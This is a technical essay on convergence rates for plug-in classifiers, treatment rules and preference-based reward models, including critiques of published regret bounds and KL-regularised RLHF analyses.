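| Margin condition, mild density | n^(−β(1+κ)/((2+κ)β+d)) | n^(−2/5) | 5.7 times as much |
| Margin condition, strong density | n^(−β(1+κ)/(2β+d)) | n^(−1/2) | 4 times as much |

In this example, applying the earlier inequality to the estimator's average squared error would give a regret bound of only n^(−1/3). Audibert and Tsybakov conclude that this inequality is unsuitable for finding the best rates. It holds for any set of scores, including the artificial model that is wrong only at near-ties, whereas their estimator is unlikely to be far off at any given point.

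The proof that no classifier can guarantee a faster rate uses a grid with q cells per side. In some cells, the probability of a "yes" differs from one half by a bump of height about q^(−β), the most that the smoothness assumption allows. Each bump points up or down independently of the others. With q of order n^(1/(2β+d)), a cell contains about q^(2β) observations, too few to reliably tell the direction of its bump, so any classifier gets a constant fraction of these cells wrong. The margin condition limits the combined share of cases in the cells with bumps to about q^(−κβ), so the regret is of order q^(−β(1+κ)), the rate in the last row of the table. This argument covers the strong density assumption when κβ ≤ d. Under the mild assumption, every cell can have a bump as long as few observations fall there, which leads to the slower rate.

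### Two conjectures about fast rates

Earlier work had pointed to a different method, empirical risk minimisation, which picks the decision rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the data without estimating probabilities. Mammen and Tsybakov study methods of this kind, using an exponent ρ that is smaller when the boundary between the two decisions is smoother. The misclassified region shrinks as n^(−κ/(2+κ+ρκ)) and the excess risk as n^(−(1+κ)/(2+κ+ρκ)), which matches the link between selection error and regret. They warn that plug-in rules cannot guarantee such fast rates. *Optimal Aggregation of Classifiers in Statistical Learning* (Tsybakov, 2004) also finds that the best rates approach 1/n.

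These results suggested that no classifier can converge faster than 1/n and that plug-in classifiers generally converge more slowly than empirical risk minimisation. Audibert and Tsybakov disprove both conjectures. They stress that the comparison between the two methods depends more on the assumptions than on the methods themselves. Earlier results for plug-in classifiers assumed smooth probabilities without a margin condition, while those for empirical risk minimisation assumed a simple boundary, and neither assumption implies the other.

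Under a hard margin, the excess risk of a plug-in classifier can fall exponentially with n, even if the probability function is only slightly smooth. Because a smooth function cannot jump across one half, there must be a region with no cases between those favouring "yes" and those favouring "no". By contrast, Audibert and Tsybakov cite a lower bound of (log n)/n for the hard-margin case when the only other assumption is that the best decision rule belongs to a simple class.

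The regret of plug-in classifiers can also fall faster than 1/n when κ is finite, which Audibert and Tsybakov call a "super-fast" rate. The exponent in the last row of the table exceeds 1 when (κ − 1)β > d. This is the condition in the preprint; the published version has κβ > d, which is not enough. In their example, the cases are spread evenly over a ball, and the probability of a "yes" is one half at the centre and falls with the square of the distance from it. Then κ is d/2, and the rate is super-fast if there are three or more features and β is large enough. But "no" is the better answer everywhere except at the centre, so a rule that always answers "no" would have no regret.

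This limitation is general. With smooth probabilities and the strong density assumption, κ cannot exceed 1 if the better response changes anywhere inside the region and β is at least 1. Suppose there is a single feature, and the reward difference between two responses changes by at most L per unit of that feature. The difference can then go from −t to t only over a distance of at least 2t/L, so the share of prompts with a gap below t shrinks no faster than in proportion to t. For smooth rewards, a κ of 3 requires prompts to become scarce near the boundary, which rules out the strong density assumption. Super-fast rates are therefore not a realistic goal when the better response depends on the prompt, but regret that falls faster than the error in the reward estimates may well be.

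### Choosing treatments and other actions

The inequalities hold for any set of options with estimated values. Qian and Murphy (2011), in *Performance Guarantees for Individualized Treatment Rules*, use clinical-trial data to predict each patient's outcome on each treatment, then recommend the treatment with the best prediction. They obtain the exponent (1 + κ)/(2 + κ) for any number of treatments, and a bound proportional to squared error under a hard margin. Only errors in the centred treatment effects matter, so shifting all of a patient's predictions equally has no effect, like adding a per-prompt constant to a reward model. The constants in their bounds grow if the trial rarely assigns some treatment, because errors about that treatment then add little to the average prediction error.

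The margin condition also helps when decisions start before all the data are in. *Functional Sequential Treatment Allocation with Covariates* (2020) studies a method that assigns treatments to patients one after another, and uses the condition to bound total regret and the expected number of patients who receive an inferior treatment. Fang, Chen and Liu (2026), in *Distribution-First Framework for Learning Risk-Sensitive Individualized Treatment Rules*, estimate the whole distribution of outcomes, so that doctors can also rank treatments by, for example, the average of their worst outcomes. The bound of twice the largest error applies here too, and a margin condition tightens it. Luo and colleagues apply the same condition to neural-network reward models.

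Even when only the decision matters, estimating values first can make regret fall faster than learning the decision rule directly. *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* (Hu, Kallus and Mao, 2020) compares the two approaches for problems such as routing vehicles when travel times are uncertain. If the cost model is correct and has a fixed number of parameters, estimating costs first gives a regret of order n^(−(1+κ)/2). Learning the rule directly gives n^(−(1+κ)/(2+κ)), up to logarithmic factors, and no method that uses only the fact that the best rule belongs to a given class can guarantee a faster rate. When κ = 1, the rates are 1/n and n^(−2/3).

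A small example in the paper shows where the difference comes from. A feature x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the right decision switches at x = 0. Both methods estimate this switching point, and an error of θ gives a regret of θ²/2. Least squares uses the size of every observed cost, so its error has variance σ²/n, where σ² is the noise variance, and its regret is σ²/(2n). The direct method picks the switching point with the lowest total cost on the data. That total changes only when the switching point moves past an observation, so the method cannot distinguish points between two neighbouring observations. In simulations with 32 to 2,048 observations, regret fell as n^(−1.02) for least squares and n^(−0.669) for the direct method, close to the predicted rates.

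The benefit of estimating first depends on having a model that can represent the true values. Qian and Murphy construct a case in which one of two treatments is better at every value of a patient feature except one, where they tie. The better treatment's advantage is a curved function of that feature, and the best straight-line fit goes below zero at one end. Even with unlimited data, choosing treatments by the sign of this fit gives a sixth of patients the wrong one, which lowers the average outcome from 4/9 (about 0.44) to 29/81 (about 0.36). A straight line that stayed above zero would fit worse but always lead to the better treatment.

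Hu and colleagues find the same reversal in an experiment on choosing the lowest-cost route through a 5 × 5 grid. The cost of each of the 40 edges depends on five features through a degree-five polynomial. Exact direct learning was too hard to compute, so they used SPO+, a training loss that approximates the cost of the resulting decisions. Estimating first had lower regret than SPO+ when the model contained the right polynomial terms. With a linear model, SPO+ had lower regret, although its regret could still be high. With a flexible kernel model, which can approximate the true costs closely but not represent them exactly, estimating first again had lower regret, only slightly above that of the correct model.

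## A neural-network reward model under a margin condition

Luo and colleagues apply the margin condition to a neural network, the kind of model that developers train on preference data. They bound its reward error, regret and selection error after N comparisons. In their setting, a prompt consists of d numerical features between 0 and 1, and every prompt has the same K responses, each with its own score from the network. Language modelling is harder, because the possible responses are practically unlimited and differ from prompt to prompt. In the simpler setting, we can see how near-ties, the smoothness of the reward and the size of the network together affect the bounds, and that some of the published bounds are weaker than they need to be.

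### From win probabilities to reward gaps

The margin condition in the previous section limited the share of prompts with small reward gaps. Luo and colleagues limit the share of prompts on which the best response only narrowly beats a rival. For every t > 0, they assume that

P(the best response wins with probability at most ½ + t) ≤ c · t^(α/(1−α)).

The parameter α lies between 0 and 1, and the exponent α/(1−α) equals the κ used earlier. For example, α = 1/2 corresponds to κ = 1, and α = 3/4 corresponds to κ = 3. As α approaches 1, the condition approaches a hard margin.

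This condition implies the earlier one. In the Bradley–Terry model, a response that leads by u wins with probability σ(u). The logistic curve is steepest at zero, where its slope is 1/4, so σ(u) − ½ is at most u/4. A prompt with a gap of at most t therefore has a win probability within t/4 of one half, and

P(gap ≤ t) ≤ c · (t/4)^κ.

The reward gaps satisfy the margin condition with the same κ and with C = c/4^κ. For the Thurstone model, the slope at zero is about 0.40 instead of 0.25, which changes only the constant. If the condition holds against each rival separately, the constant also grows by a factor of at most K − 1.

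In one of the paper's examples, each prompt has two responses, and the better one's win probability is spread evenly between 50% and 100% across prompts. This probability is within t of one half for a share 2t of prompts, so c = 2 and κ = 1. The inequality then gives an upper bound of 10% on the share of prompts with a reward gap below 0.2, and the exact share is 9.97%.

### Why the published exponents are too small

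Leaving out constants, Luo and colleagues prove that

- regret is at most of order (ε²)^(1/(3−2α)), or (ε²)^(1/3) without a margin condition;
- selection error is at most of order (ε²)^(α/(3−2α)).

The argument in the previous section gives larger exponents on ε², and therefore smaller bounds when ε² is below 1. The exponents are 1/(2−α) for regret with the margin condition, 1/2 for regret without it, and α/(2−α) for selection error.

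| α | κ | Regret, Luo and colleagues | Regret, sharper argument | Selection error, Luo and colleagues | Selection error, sharper argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 3/4 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| close to 1 | ∞ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With α = 1/2 and a reward error of 0.001, the published exponents give a regret of 0.032 and a selection error of 0.18. The sharper exponents give 0.01 and 0.10.

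The difference comes from a single step. Let X be the sum of the absolute errors in the K estimated rewards at a prompt, and pick a threshold t. As before, a wrong choice requires either a gap of at most t or an X above t. Small gaps contribute at most C t^(1+κ) to the regret in both arguments. On prompts where X exceeds t, Luo and colleagues charge the full range of the rewards. Such prompts make up at most Kε²/t² of the total, so their bound is

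regret ≤ C t^(1+κ) + (reward range) · Kε²/t².

But a wrong choice can never lose more than X, the sum of the errors at that prompt. If the rewards range from −2 to 2 and the errors at a prompt add up to 0.1, the loss there is at most 0.1, whereas the range alone would allow a loss of 4. Using this limit, as in the previous section, changes the second term to Kε²/t and gives the better exponent. Under a hard margin, t can stay fixed at the smallest gap, so the choice of bound affects only the constant and the two exponents agree.

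The published proof also needs a small repair when there are more than two responses. It assumes that a wrong choice loses at most t whenever the gap is at most t, but the loss can be larger if the model picks a much worse third response. This can happen only when X exceeds t, so the second term can include this case, and the stated exponents still hold.

Luo and colleagues obtain the selection bound by raising the regret bound to the power α, which is the earlier conversion from regret to selection error. That conversion cannot be improved, so the weak selection exponent is entirely due to the regret bound. Replacing 1/(3−2α) with 1/(2−α) strengthens both bounds. Luo and colleagues put the selection result in an appendix, as a complement to the regret bound, because reinforcement learning does not aim to reproduce labels.

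A related result in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) confirms the exponent of 1/2 without a margin condition. It bounds how far a model's rate of agreement with a labeller, on random pairs of responses, falls below the highest rate any model could achieve. This shortfall is at most √2 times the square root of the excess logistic loss, which is the amount by which the model's expected training loss exceeds the minimum. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the excess loss is at most one eighth of the mean squared error in the reward differences, so the shortfall is at most half the root-mean-square error in those differences.

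### How fast the reward error falls

The networks in these theorems consist of ReLU units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The width of a network is the number of units in a layer, and its depth is the number of layers. A larger network can approximate a complicated reward function more closely, but it can also fit more of the noise in the labels.

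Luo and colleagues let β and d determine the width and make the network deeper as the data grow. They prefer depth because the number of parameters grows in proportion to depth but with the square of width. If the depth is proportional to M, leaving out logarithms, the part of their bound that covers the network's inability to represent the reward falls as M^(−2β/d). The part that covers the noise in N labels grows as M/√N. The two are equal when M is N^(d/(2d+4β)), which gives

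ε² of order N^(−β/(2β+d)), times (log N)².

Here β is the smoothness of the reward as a function of the prompt. The bound also requires good coverage, meaning that the comparisons link all K responses often enough. Substituting this bound into the regret bound gives regret of order N^(−β/((2β+d)(3−2α))), again up to logarithmic factors.

Stone showed in 1982 that the best achievable squared error in ordinary regression falls as N^(−2β/(2β+d)). The exponent in Luo and colleagues' bound is half as large because of two steps in their proof. First, they bound the drop in likelihood from an imperfect network by a multiple of the network's error, but the expected likelihood is flat at its maximum, so a small error of δ lowers it only in proportion to δ². Second, their bound on the noise has to hold for every network of the given size, although the relevant fluctuations are smaller for networks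 close to the true reward. Fixing both steps would square both parts of the bound, which would double the exponent without changing the best depth.

*Deep Ranking with Heterogeneous Effects* (Luo, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the 2025 paper, reaches the doubled exponent in a closely related model, with a network of the same width and essentially the same depth. Its model adds a fixed score for each item to a neural-network function of the item's features in that comparison. These fixed scores add a term of √(n/N) to the root-mean-square error, where n is the number of items. In a typical preference dataset, every response appears in one comparison, so n = 2N and this term does not shrink as N grows. A language-model reward therefore has to come entirely from shared features. The 2026 result suggests that the slower rate in the 2025 theorem comes from the proof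 and not from neural networks, though it does not revise that theorem. The exponents for the 2025 theorem are those of its May 2025 version, which Luo, Fang and colleagues list as due to appear at the 2026 SIGKDD conference.

The logarithms may also be avoidable, since *Optimal approximation of smooth functions by ReLU neural networks* (2026) removes them for ordinary regression with normally distributed noise.

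Sun and colleagues have a different bound for networks that take an embedding of both the prompt and the response, which is closer to how language-model rewards work. They measure the error in the predicted preference probabilities by a capped version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Up to the depth of the network and logarithms, their bound falls as

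n^(−(1+a)β/((1+a)β+d)),

where a describes the regularity of the true probabilities. (They call it α, but it has nothing to do with the margin.) With a = 1, the exponent is the classical one. With a = 0, it is β/(β+d), which is still larger than Luo and colleagues' β/(2β+d). Their theorem also allows for imperfect training, as long as the network's loss comes close enough to the lowest possible one, whereas Luo and colleagues assume that training finds the exact maximum.

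Sun and colleagues have to divide the error in the preference probabilities by p(1 − p) to get the error in the rewards, where p is close to the true preference probability. This multiplies the error by 4 when two responses have equal rewards and by 57 at a reward gap of 4, so they recommend comparing responses that are fairly close in reward. The resulting bound holds on a large part of the embedding space but not necessarily everywhere, so it may not cover the greedy choice.

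### How much data the bounds require

The next table shows how much the choice of argument matters for d = 10 features, smoothness β = 2 and α = 1/2, leaving out constants and logarithms. The last row uses the rate that Audibert and Tsybakov prove for their local polynomial estimator with two responses, assuming prompts are not scarce anywhere.

| Argument | Reward error | Regret | Data needed to halve regret | Data needed to halve selection error |
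|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | N^(−1/7) | N^(−1/14) | 16,384 times as much | 268 million times |
| Same reward error, sharper conversion | N^(−1/7) | N^(−2/21) | 1,448 times | 2.1 million times |
| Classical reward error, sharper conversion | N^(−2/7) | N^(−4/21) | 38 times | 1,448 times |
| Local polynomials | N^(−2/7) | N^(−2/7) | 11 times | 128 times |

In every row, making selection error small takes far more data than making regret small. The last row improves on the third because the local polynomial estimator is unlikely to be far off at any given prompt, while the neural-network theorems control only an average error. Luo, Fang and colleagues say that extending their results to a uniform bound may require new techniques, because a network's largest error is hard to control.

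The first row's rates are useful only for enormous datasets. The factor (log N)² N^(−1/7) rises until N reaches about 1.2 million, then falls. The constant in front includes (β + 1)⁴ d^(β+1) for whole-number β, which is 81,000 here. For two responses and 16,384 comparisons, the bound on ε² is about 2.7 million if the remaining constants equal 1, but ε² cannot exceed 32 when the true and estimated rewards stay between −2 and 2.

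Real embeddings have far more than ten features. With d = 1,000, even the rate in the last row becomes N^(−1/251), and halving the regret would take 2^251 times as much data. Smoothness alone therefore cannot explain why reward models learn anything useful from text. The reward must have a simpler structure. It might, for example, depend mostly on a few directions in the embedding space.

### Two experiments with simulated labels

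Luo and colleagues test their theory on simulated prompts with ten evenly spread features and two responses. One response has reward 2 sin(4z) and the other has reward −2 sin(4z), where z is a randomly weighted sum of the sines of the features. The gap between the rewards is therefore 4|sin(4z)|, which ranges from 0 to 4. Labels follow either the Bradley–Terry or the Thurstone model. Each run uses 16,384 comparisons for training, 8,192 for evaluation during development and 16,384 for testing. Luo and colleagues repeat each run 50 times.

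This problem has κ = 1 because the sine crosses zero with a nonzero slope, so the share of prompts with a gap below a small value t is roughly proportional to t. If 4z were spread evenly over whole periods of the sine, about 8% of prompts would have a gap below 0.5 and about 16% would have a gap below 1.

The first experiment uses networks from 4 to 4,096 units wide and from 3 to 13 layers deep. Regret falls as the network grows, then rises once it becomes too large, which fits the trade-off between representing the reward and fitting noise. A wide range of intermediate sizes does almost equally well, so developers would not need to know the smoothness of the reward to choose a good size. But the amount of training data is the same throughout, so the experiment does not test how fast regret falls with N.

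The experiment also does not test the networks in the theorem. For 16,384 comparisons, ten features and β = 2, the theorem's formulas give a width of about a million units and a depth of 48,384 layers. The experiment suggests that much smaller networks are enough.

The second experiment fixes the width at 64 and the depth at 4 and makes some of the labels ambiguous. The authors replace the true win probabilities of 10% to 80% of the training and evaluation comparisons with random numbers between 0.4 and 0.6, then measure regret on clean test data. As the share of ambiguous labels rises, regret increases and varies more across runs. The authors conclude that careful data curation matters and that developers may need to filter out ambiguous comparisons.

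The new probabilities average one half and do not depend on which response is better, so each affected label amounts to a coin toss. If a share m of the labels are coin tosses, a response with a true win probability of p gets a share

½ + (1 − m)(p − ½)

of the labels. With m = 0.8, a response that people prefer 98% of the time wins only 60% of the labels. It still wins more than half, so with unlimited data the greedy choice would remain correct. The exponent κ does not change either. For κ = 1, the share of prompts with a win probability close to one half is five times as large, but it still shrinks in proportion to t. The experiment therefore varies the constant in the margin condition and leaves α at 1/2, so it cannot show whether regret depends on α as the theorem predicts.

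The coin tosses mainly waste data. Near a tie, they multiply each label's information about the reward difference by (1 − m)². With m = 0.8, the 16,384 labels carry about as much information as 655 clean ones. If a developer could find and remove the coin tosses, the remaining 3,277 labels would carry five times as much information as the full set.

In real near-ties, the ambiguity comes from the responses rather than from careless labelling. Removing them from the training data does not make them rarer among the prompts that the reward model later has to judge. It also removes the most informative comparisons, which are those near the boundary where the better response changes. The experiment supports filtering out random labels but provides little evidence for filtering out near-ties.

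The authors attribute the sharper regret bound to the high-quality comparison data that the margin condition implies. In the theorem, however, α affects only the step from reward error to regret. The bound on reward error gets worse when rewards are far apart, because the proof divides by the least information any comparison can carry, which is 0.018 for reward differences of up to 4. Clear preferences help in the theorem because a given reward error then changes fewer choices.

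An appendix repeats both experiments with two other reward functions, a polynomial multiplied by a bell curve and a sum of two sines. The outcome measured is again regret, and the pattern is the same. The paper doesn't report selection error for any of the experiments, although wrong choices are easy to count in a simulation, so the selection bound remains purely theoretical.

### Can the margin condition be checked?

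Luo and colleagues argue that their condition is practical because developers can verify it from estimated win probabilities, whereas assumptions about the unknown reward function are often impossible to verify. But under the Bradley–Terry model, a win probability determines the reward difference and vice versa, so neither kind of condition is easier to check unless the data contain repeated judgements of the same pair.

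Preference datasets rarely compare the same two responses often enough to estimate how often one beats the other. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a survey, lists HH-RLHF, a public dataset about helpful and harmless responses, with 160,000 comparisons of 320,000 responses, so each pair is compared only once. Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of different language models, has 136,000 comparisons among only 53 models, or roughly 100 per pair of models on average. But those win rates are averages over many prompts, so they don't show how many individual prompts are near-ties.

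A second label for each pair would not settle the question. Two labellers would agree about 75% of the time if 85% of people preferred the better response on every prompt, which would be a hard margin. They would agree equally often if half of the prompts were near-ties, where labellers agree half the time, and labellers were unanimous on the other half.

To tell whether a win probability is within 0.05 of one half, a developer would want a standard error of about 0.025, which takes 400 labels for one pair. Labeling 400 pairs this way would take 160,000 labels, as many as HH-RLHF contains. Even then, the result would describe only gaps of about 0.2 or more.

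The alternative is to use the reward model's own estimated gaps. If the largest error at a prompt is e, the estimated gap is off by at most 2e, and it follows that

P(gap ≤ t) ≤ P(estimated gap ≤ 2t) + 4ε²/t².

A developer can measure the first term on new prompts. With a reward error of ε² = 0.001, the second term is 10% at t = 0.2, 40% at t = 0.1 and more than 100% at t = 0.05. When κ = 1, the regret bound needs the margin condition at a threshold of about (ε²)^(1/3), which is 0.1 here, and a second term of 40% makes the check too imprecise to be of much use. The check also requires a value for ε², which can't be calculated because nobody observes the true rewards. Estimated win probabilities can show that near-ties are common, or that moderately small gaps are rare, but they can't establish the exponent κ, which describes gaps all the way down to zero.

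Any such check also assumes that a single reward function explains all the comparisons. Suppose 73% of people prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C. The Bradley–Terry model then requires 88% to prefer A to C. If only 73% do, the three responses still have a clear order, but no set of rewards reproduces all three percentages. Wills and colleagues measure this mismatch by summing the log-odds around each triangle of responses, which always gives zero under the Bradley–Terry model. They prove that when the log-odds and the scores are bounded, the excess logistic loss is at least a constant multiple of the average square of this sum, however large the network. Luo and colleagues' simulations could not reveal this mismatch because they used only two responses, and it takes at least three to form a triangle.

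## Picking the top response or matching a whole distribution

Developers often use a reward model to retrain a language model, which then samples its responses from a probability distribution. A reward model can rank the best response first and still lead to the wrong probabilities. Kang evaluates the same fitted reward by both its top response and the random policy it produces. If every prompt has a clear winner, the chance of picking the wrong top response falls exponentially with the sample size n, while the upper bound on the policy's error falls only as 1/n. Near-ties shrink the advantage of picking the top response and can reverse it.

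### A policy that stays close to a reference model

Let π₀(y) be the probability that a reference model, usually the language model before this stage of training, gives response y. Developers want a policy π that earns a high average reward without moving too far from π₀. Human comparisons cover only a tiny part of what a language model can write. If training maximised the learned reward alone, the model might fill its answers with bold words and emoji, as Zhao, Ye and colleagues warn in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024). At each prompt, developers therefore maximise

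J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − (1/η) KL(π‖π₀).

Here KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. A larger η weakens the penalty.

To find the best policy, define π_r(y) = π₀(y) e^(η r(y)) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = (1/η) log(π_r(y)/π₀(y)) + (1/η) log Z, and substituting this into J gives

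J(π) = (1/η) log Z − (1/η) KL(π‖π_r).

The first term does not depend on π, and the second is zero only when π equals π_r. So π_r is the unique best policy, called the KL-regularised policy. Adding a constant to every reward changes Z but not the policy.

This policy depends on the gaps between the rewards, not just their order. With three equally likely responses under the reference model and η = 1, rewards of 0, 1 and 2 give the top response a probability of 67%. Rewards of 0, 1.9 and 2 have the same order but give it a probability of only 49%.

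Kang's term "temperature-zero regret" refers to the response with the highest reward, which may not be the one the policy gives most often. For example, if the reference model gives the three responses probabilities of 10%, 80% and 10%, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, the policy gives the middle response 72% of the time. A user who always took the most probable response would get the middle one. As η grows, the policy puts more of its probability on the response with the highest reward, which is the greedy choice of the earlier sections.

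### Why the policy needs no margin

Let π* be the KL-regularised policy for the true reward and π̂ the one for the fitted reward. The formula for J, applied to the true reward, gives

J(π*) − J(π̂) = (1/η) KL(π̂‖π*).

The average of this over prompts is the KL-regularised regret. To relate it to the reward error, write Δ(y) = r̂(y) − r*(y) and move gradually from the true reward to the fitted one along r* + sΔ, with s going from 0 to 1. Differentiating the divergence along this path and integrating gives, at each prompt,

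J(π*) − J(π̂) = η ∫₀¹ s · Var_s(Δ) ds,

where Var_s(Δ) is the variance of the error over responses drawn from the policy for r* + sΔ. This variance is at most the sum of the squared errors, and the integral of s is one half. Averaging over prompts, we get

KL-regularised regret ≤ (η/2) ε².

Zhao and colleagues derive a similar expression, η times the variance at one intermediate reward. They state it as an equality, but it omits a factor between 0 and 1, so it is an upper bound.

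Suppose the true rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and the fitted rewards are 0, 1.9 and 2. The greedy choice is correct, but the KL-regularised regret is 0.094. If the middle fitted reward is 1.09 instead, the error is a tenth as large and the KL-regularised regret falls by a factor of about 120, to 0.0008.

Without a margin condition, the regret of the greedy choice is at most of order ε, and it can be much larger than ε² when errors are small. The two rules differ because swapping two nearly equal top scores changes which response the greedy rule picks but hardly changes the policy's probabilities.

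The squared bound stops being useful when η is very large. KL-regularised regret is also at most twice the largest error, by the same argument as for the greedy choice, and for large η this linear bound can be smaller than the squared one.

Low KL-regularised regret does not guarantee a good top response. Suppose the reference model gives response A 99.9% of the time and B 0.1%. The true rewards for A and B are 1 and 0, and the fitted rewards are 1 and 2. With η = 1, the KL-regularised regret is only 0.003, because the new policy still rarely gives B. But the greedy choice, which maximises the fitted reward, is B, and its regret is 1.

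### From 1/n to log T

For a correct reward model with a fixed number of parameters, ε² normally falls as 1/n, and the KL-regularised regret then falls at least as fast. Earlier analyses treated the problem like ordinary reward maximisation and gave only a 1/√n guarantee. Zhao and colleagues obtained the first guarantee of order 1/n in this setting. Their method collects comparisons of responses from the reference model and fits a reward, then collects comparisons of responses from the resulting policy and refits the reward on all the data. They also prove that no method can guarantee a faster rate, whether people give ratings or comparisons.

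In online learning, developers collect a comparison in each of T rounds and update the policy as they go. If the regret in round t is c/t, the total over T rounds is about c log T. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proves a total regret of order log T for learning from ratings. Its method adds a bonus to the scores of responses about which the data provide little information, so that the policy tries them more often.

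Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, showed that the bonus is unnecessary and that comparisons are enough. They call their method "greedy" because it computes the policy directly from the current reward estimate, but the policy still samples its responses. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, every such policy gives each response at least e^(−η) and at most e^η times its probability under the reference model. The policy can therefore still sample any response the reference model can produce, so the data keep correcting the reward estimates for all of them.

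Wu and colleagues prove that total regret is of order log T online and that regret from a fixed dataset is of order 1/n. The constants in these bounds grow quickly with η. To reach a KL-regularised regret of ε from comparisons of reference-model responses, the theorem requires 6η e^(2η+1)/ε comparisons, times a logarithm that depends on the number of candidate rewards. The factor 6η e^(2η+1) is 121 at η = 1 and about 1.8 million at η = 5. In their simulations at η = 1, greedy sampling had only slightly higher total regret than methods with a bonus.

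In *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026) study how these rates depend on the strength of regularisation, in a setting with K options, noisy ratings and no prompts. They prove that under strong regularisation, worst-case total regret is at least of order ηK log T, so the log T factor is unavoidable. When η exceeds about √(T/K), the penalty has little effect and total regret returns to order √(KT), as in ordinary bandit problems.

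The bounds for greedy sampling also contained the eluder dimension, which measures how often new data can differ from a model's predictions and can be large for flexible models. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) removes it for both ratings and comparisons. The paper's bound for ratings still contains e^(2η), which grows as regularisation weakens, so greedy sampling has a better guarantee than exploration bonuses only when regularisation is strong.

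The rate also holds for other penalties. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) derives a squared-error bound for a broad family of divergences. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) swaps the two distributions in the KL penalty and again obtains a rate of order 1/n from a fixed dataset, provided the data cover the responses that the optimal policy gives.

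### An exponential rate for the top response

Kang assumes that every prompt has a hard margin and that the true reward belongs to the class of rewards being fitted. Then, after n comparisons of reference-model responses, the greedy choice has regret at most A·e^(−cn), where the constants A and c depend on the class. This bound halves with every additional 0.69/c comparisons. Its sum over all n is finite, so the total online regret stays bounded however many rounds there are.

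The bounded total counts the loss from the response that the fitted reward ranks first. Users in online learning instead receive responses sampled from the policy, so the total does not measure their loss. With true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, a uniform reference and η = 1, even the optimal policy's average reward is 0.42 below that of the best response. Users' total loss therefore grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

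Kang's theorem also covers direct preference optimisation, where the implied reward of a response is (1/η) log(π(y)/π₀(y)), up to a per-prompt constant. The greedy choice is then the response whose probability rises by the largest factor from π₀ to π.

The proof starts from the first section's result that the greedy choice is correct if every score is off by less than half the gap. So any two rewards in the class that differ everywhere by less than half the margin have the same top response at almost every prompt. Kang assumes that the class is compact, which means every reward in it lies close to one of a finite set of rewards. The class therefore contains only finitely many distinct rules for choosing the top response. Any two different rules disagree on at least some minimum share of prompts, and at each disagreement the wrong choice lowers the reward by at least the margin. The regret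 of any fit is therefore either zero or above a fixed level.

The next step relates regret to training loss. A fitted reward has the same expected logistic loss as the true reward only if the two are equal after centring. Fits with regret above the fixed level form a compact set on which the excess loss is always positive, so the minimum excess loss on that set, γ, is also positive.

A bad fit can have the lowest loss on the training data only if chance moves some average loss by at least γ/2. For a single reward, the probability of a fixed deviation falls exponentially with n. Kang extends this to the whole class with a finite set of N rewards that comes within γ/32 of every member. For pairwise comparisons, the result is

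regret ≤ 2 · (largest possible loss) · N · e^(−cn), with c = γ² / (128 (log 2 + 2B)²),

where B is the largest absolute value of a centred reward. The online proof has to allow for data from a changing policy. Each policy gives every response at least e^(−2ηB) times its reference probability, so γ shrinks by a factor of at most e^(4ηB) and c by at most e^(8ηB). With η = B = 1, this multiplies the number of comparisons by about 3,000.

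The bounds based on mean squared error remain polynomial even under a hard margin, because they allow for errors that are usually small but occasionally large. Suppose two responses have a gap of 0.5 and the estimated difference has a mean squared error of 0.01. That is consistent with an estimate that is exact 96% of the time and off by 0.5 otherwise, so the error rate could be as high as 4%. If the estimate is normally distributed, the chance of a wrong choice is only 3 in 10 million. With four times as much data, the 4% bound falls to 1%, and the chance of a wrong choice in the normal case falls to about 10⁻²³.

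Kang gets the exponential rate by bounding the probability of a large error directly, as the earlier argument for two repeatedly compared responses did.

Kang's constants, however, are extremely conservative. Consider a case with two equally likely responses, A and B, and only two candidate rewards, which favor A and B respectively by 0.27. Kang's formula requires about 2.2 million comparisons to keep the regret below 1% of that gap. The direct bound for two responses requires about 1,000, even though half of the random pairs contain the same response twice. The theorem shows how regret eventually behaves but helps little in choosing a dataset size.

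### A simulation with six responses

Kang tests the prediction on a problem adapted from Wu and colleagues. Each prompt and each of the six fixed responses has five features. The reward is a weighted sum of products of prompt and response features, with 25 unknown weights between 0 and 1. Kang draws 20,000 prompts and searches for a set of weights and responses that gives every prompt a gap of at least 0.2. The 47th attempt succeeds, with a smallest gap of 0.27 and an average gap of 1.9.

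In the online experiment, both responses in each comparison come from the current policy. Kang repeats the experiment 50 times for each of three values of η. In all three cases, regret per round falls to nearly zero well before round 100, and total regret then stops growing.

The offline experiment uses 200 independent datasets of randomly paired responses. Kang fits two curves to the average regret between 100 and 1,000 comparisons. The exponential curve, which halves about every 144 comparisons, has an R² of 0.875 on a logarithmic scale, and the curve proportional to 1/n has an R² of 0.656.

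The comparison between these two fits is weaker evidence for an exponential rate than it appears, because the exponential curve has two adjustable parameters and the 1/n curve has only one. Between 100 and 1,000 preference comparisons, the fitted exponential falls by a factor of 77, but a curve proportional to n^(−1.9) would fall by about as much. A fair test would also fit the exponent of n instead of fixing it at −1.

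The fit also starts at 100 comparisons, when most of the learning is already over. At that point the exponential curve gives a regret of about 0.0001. Since every mistake has a regret of at least 0.27, the greedy choice is wrong on at most 0.04% of prompts.

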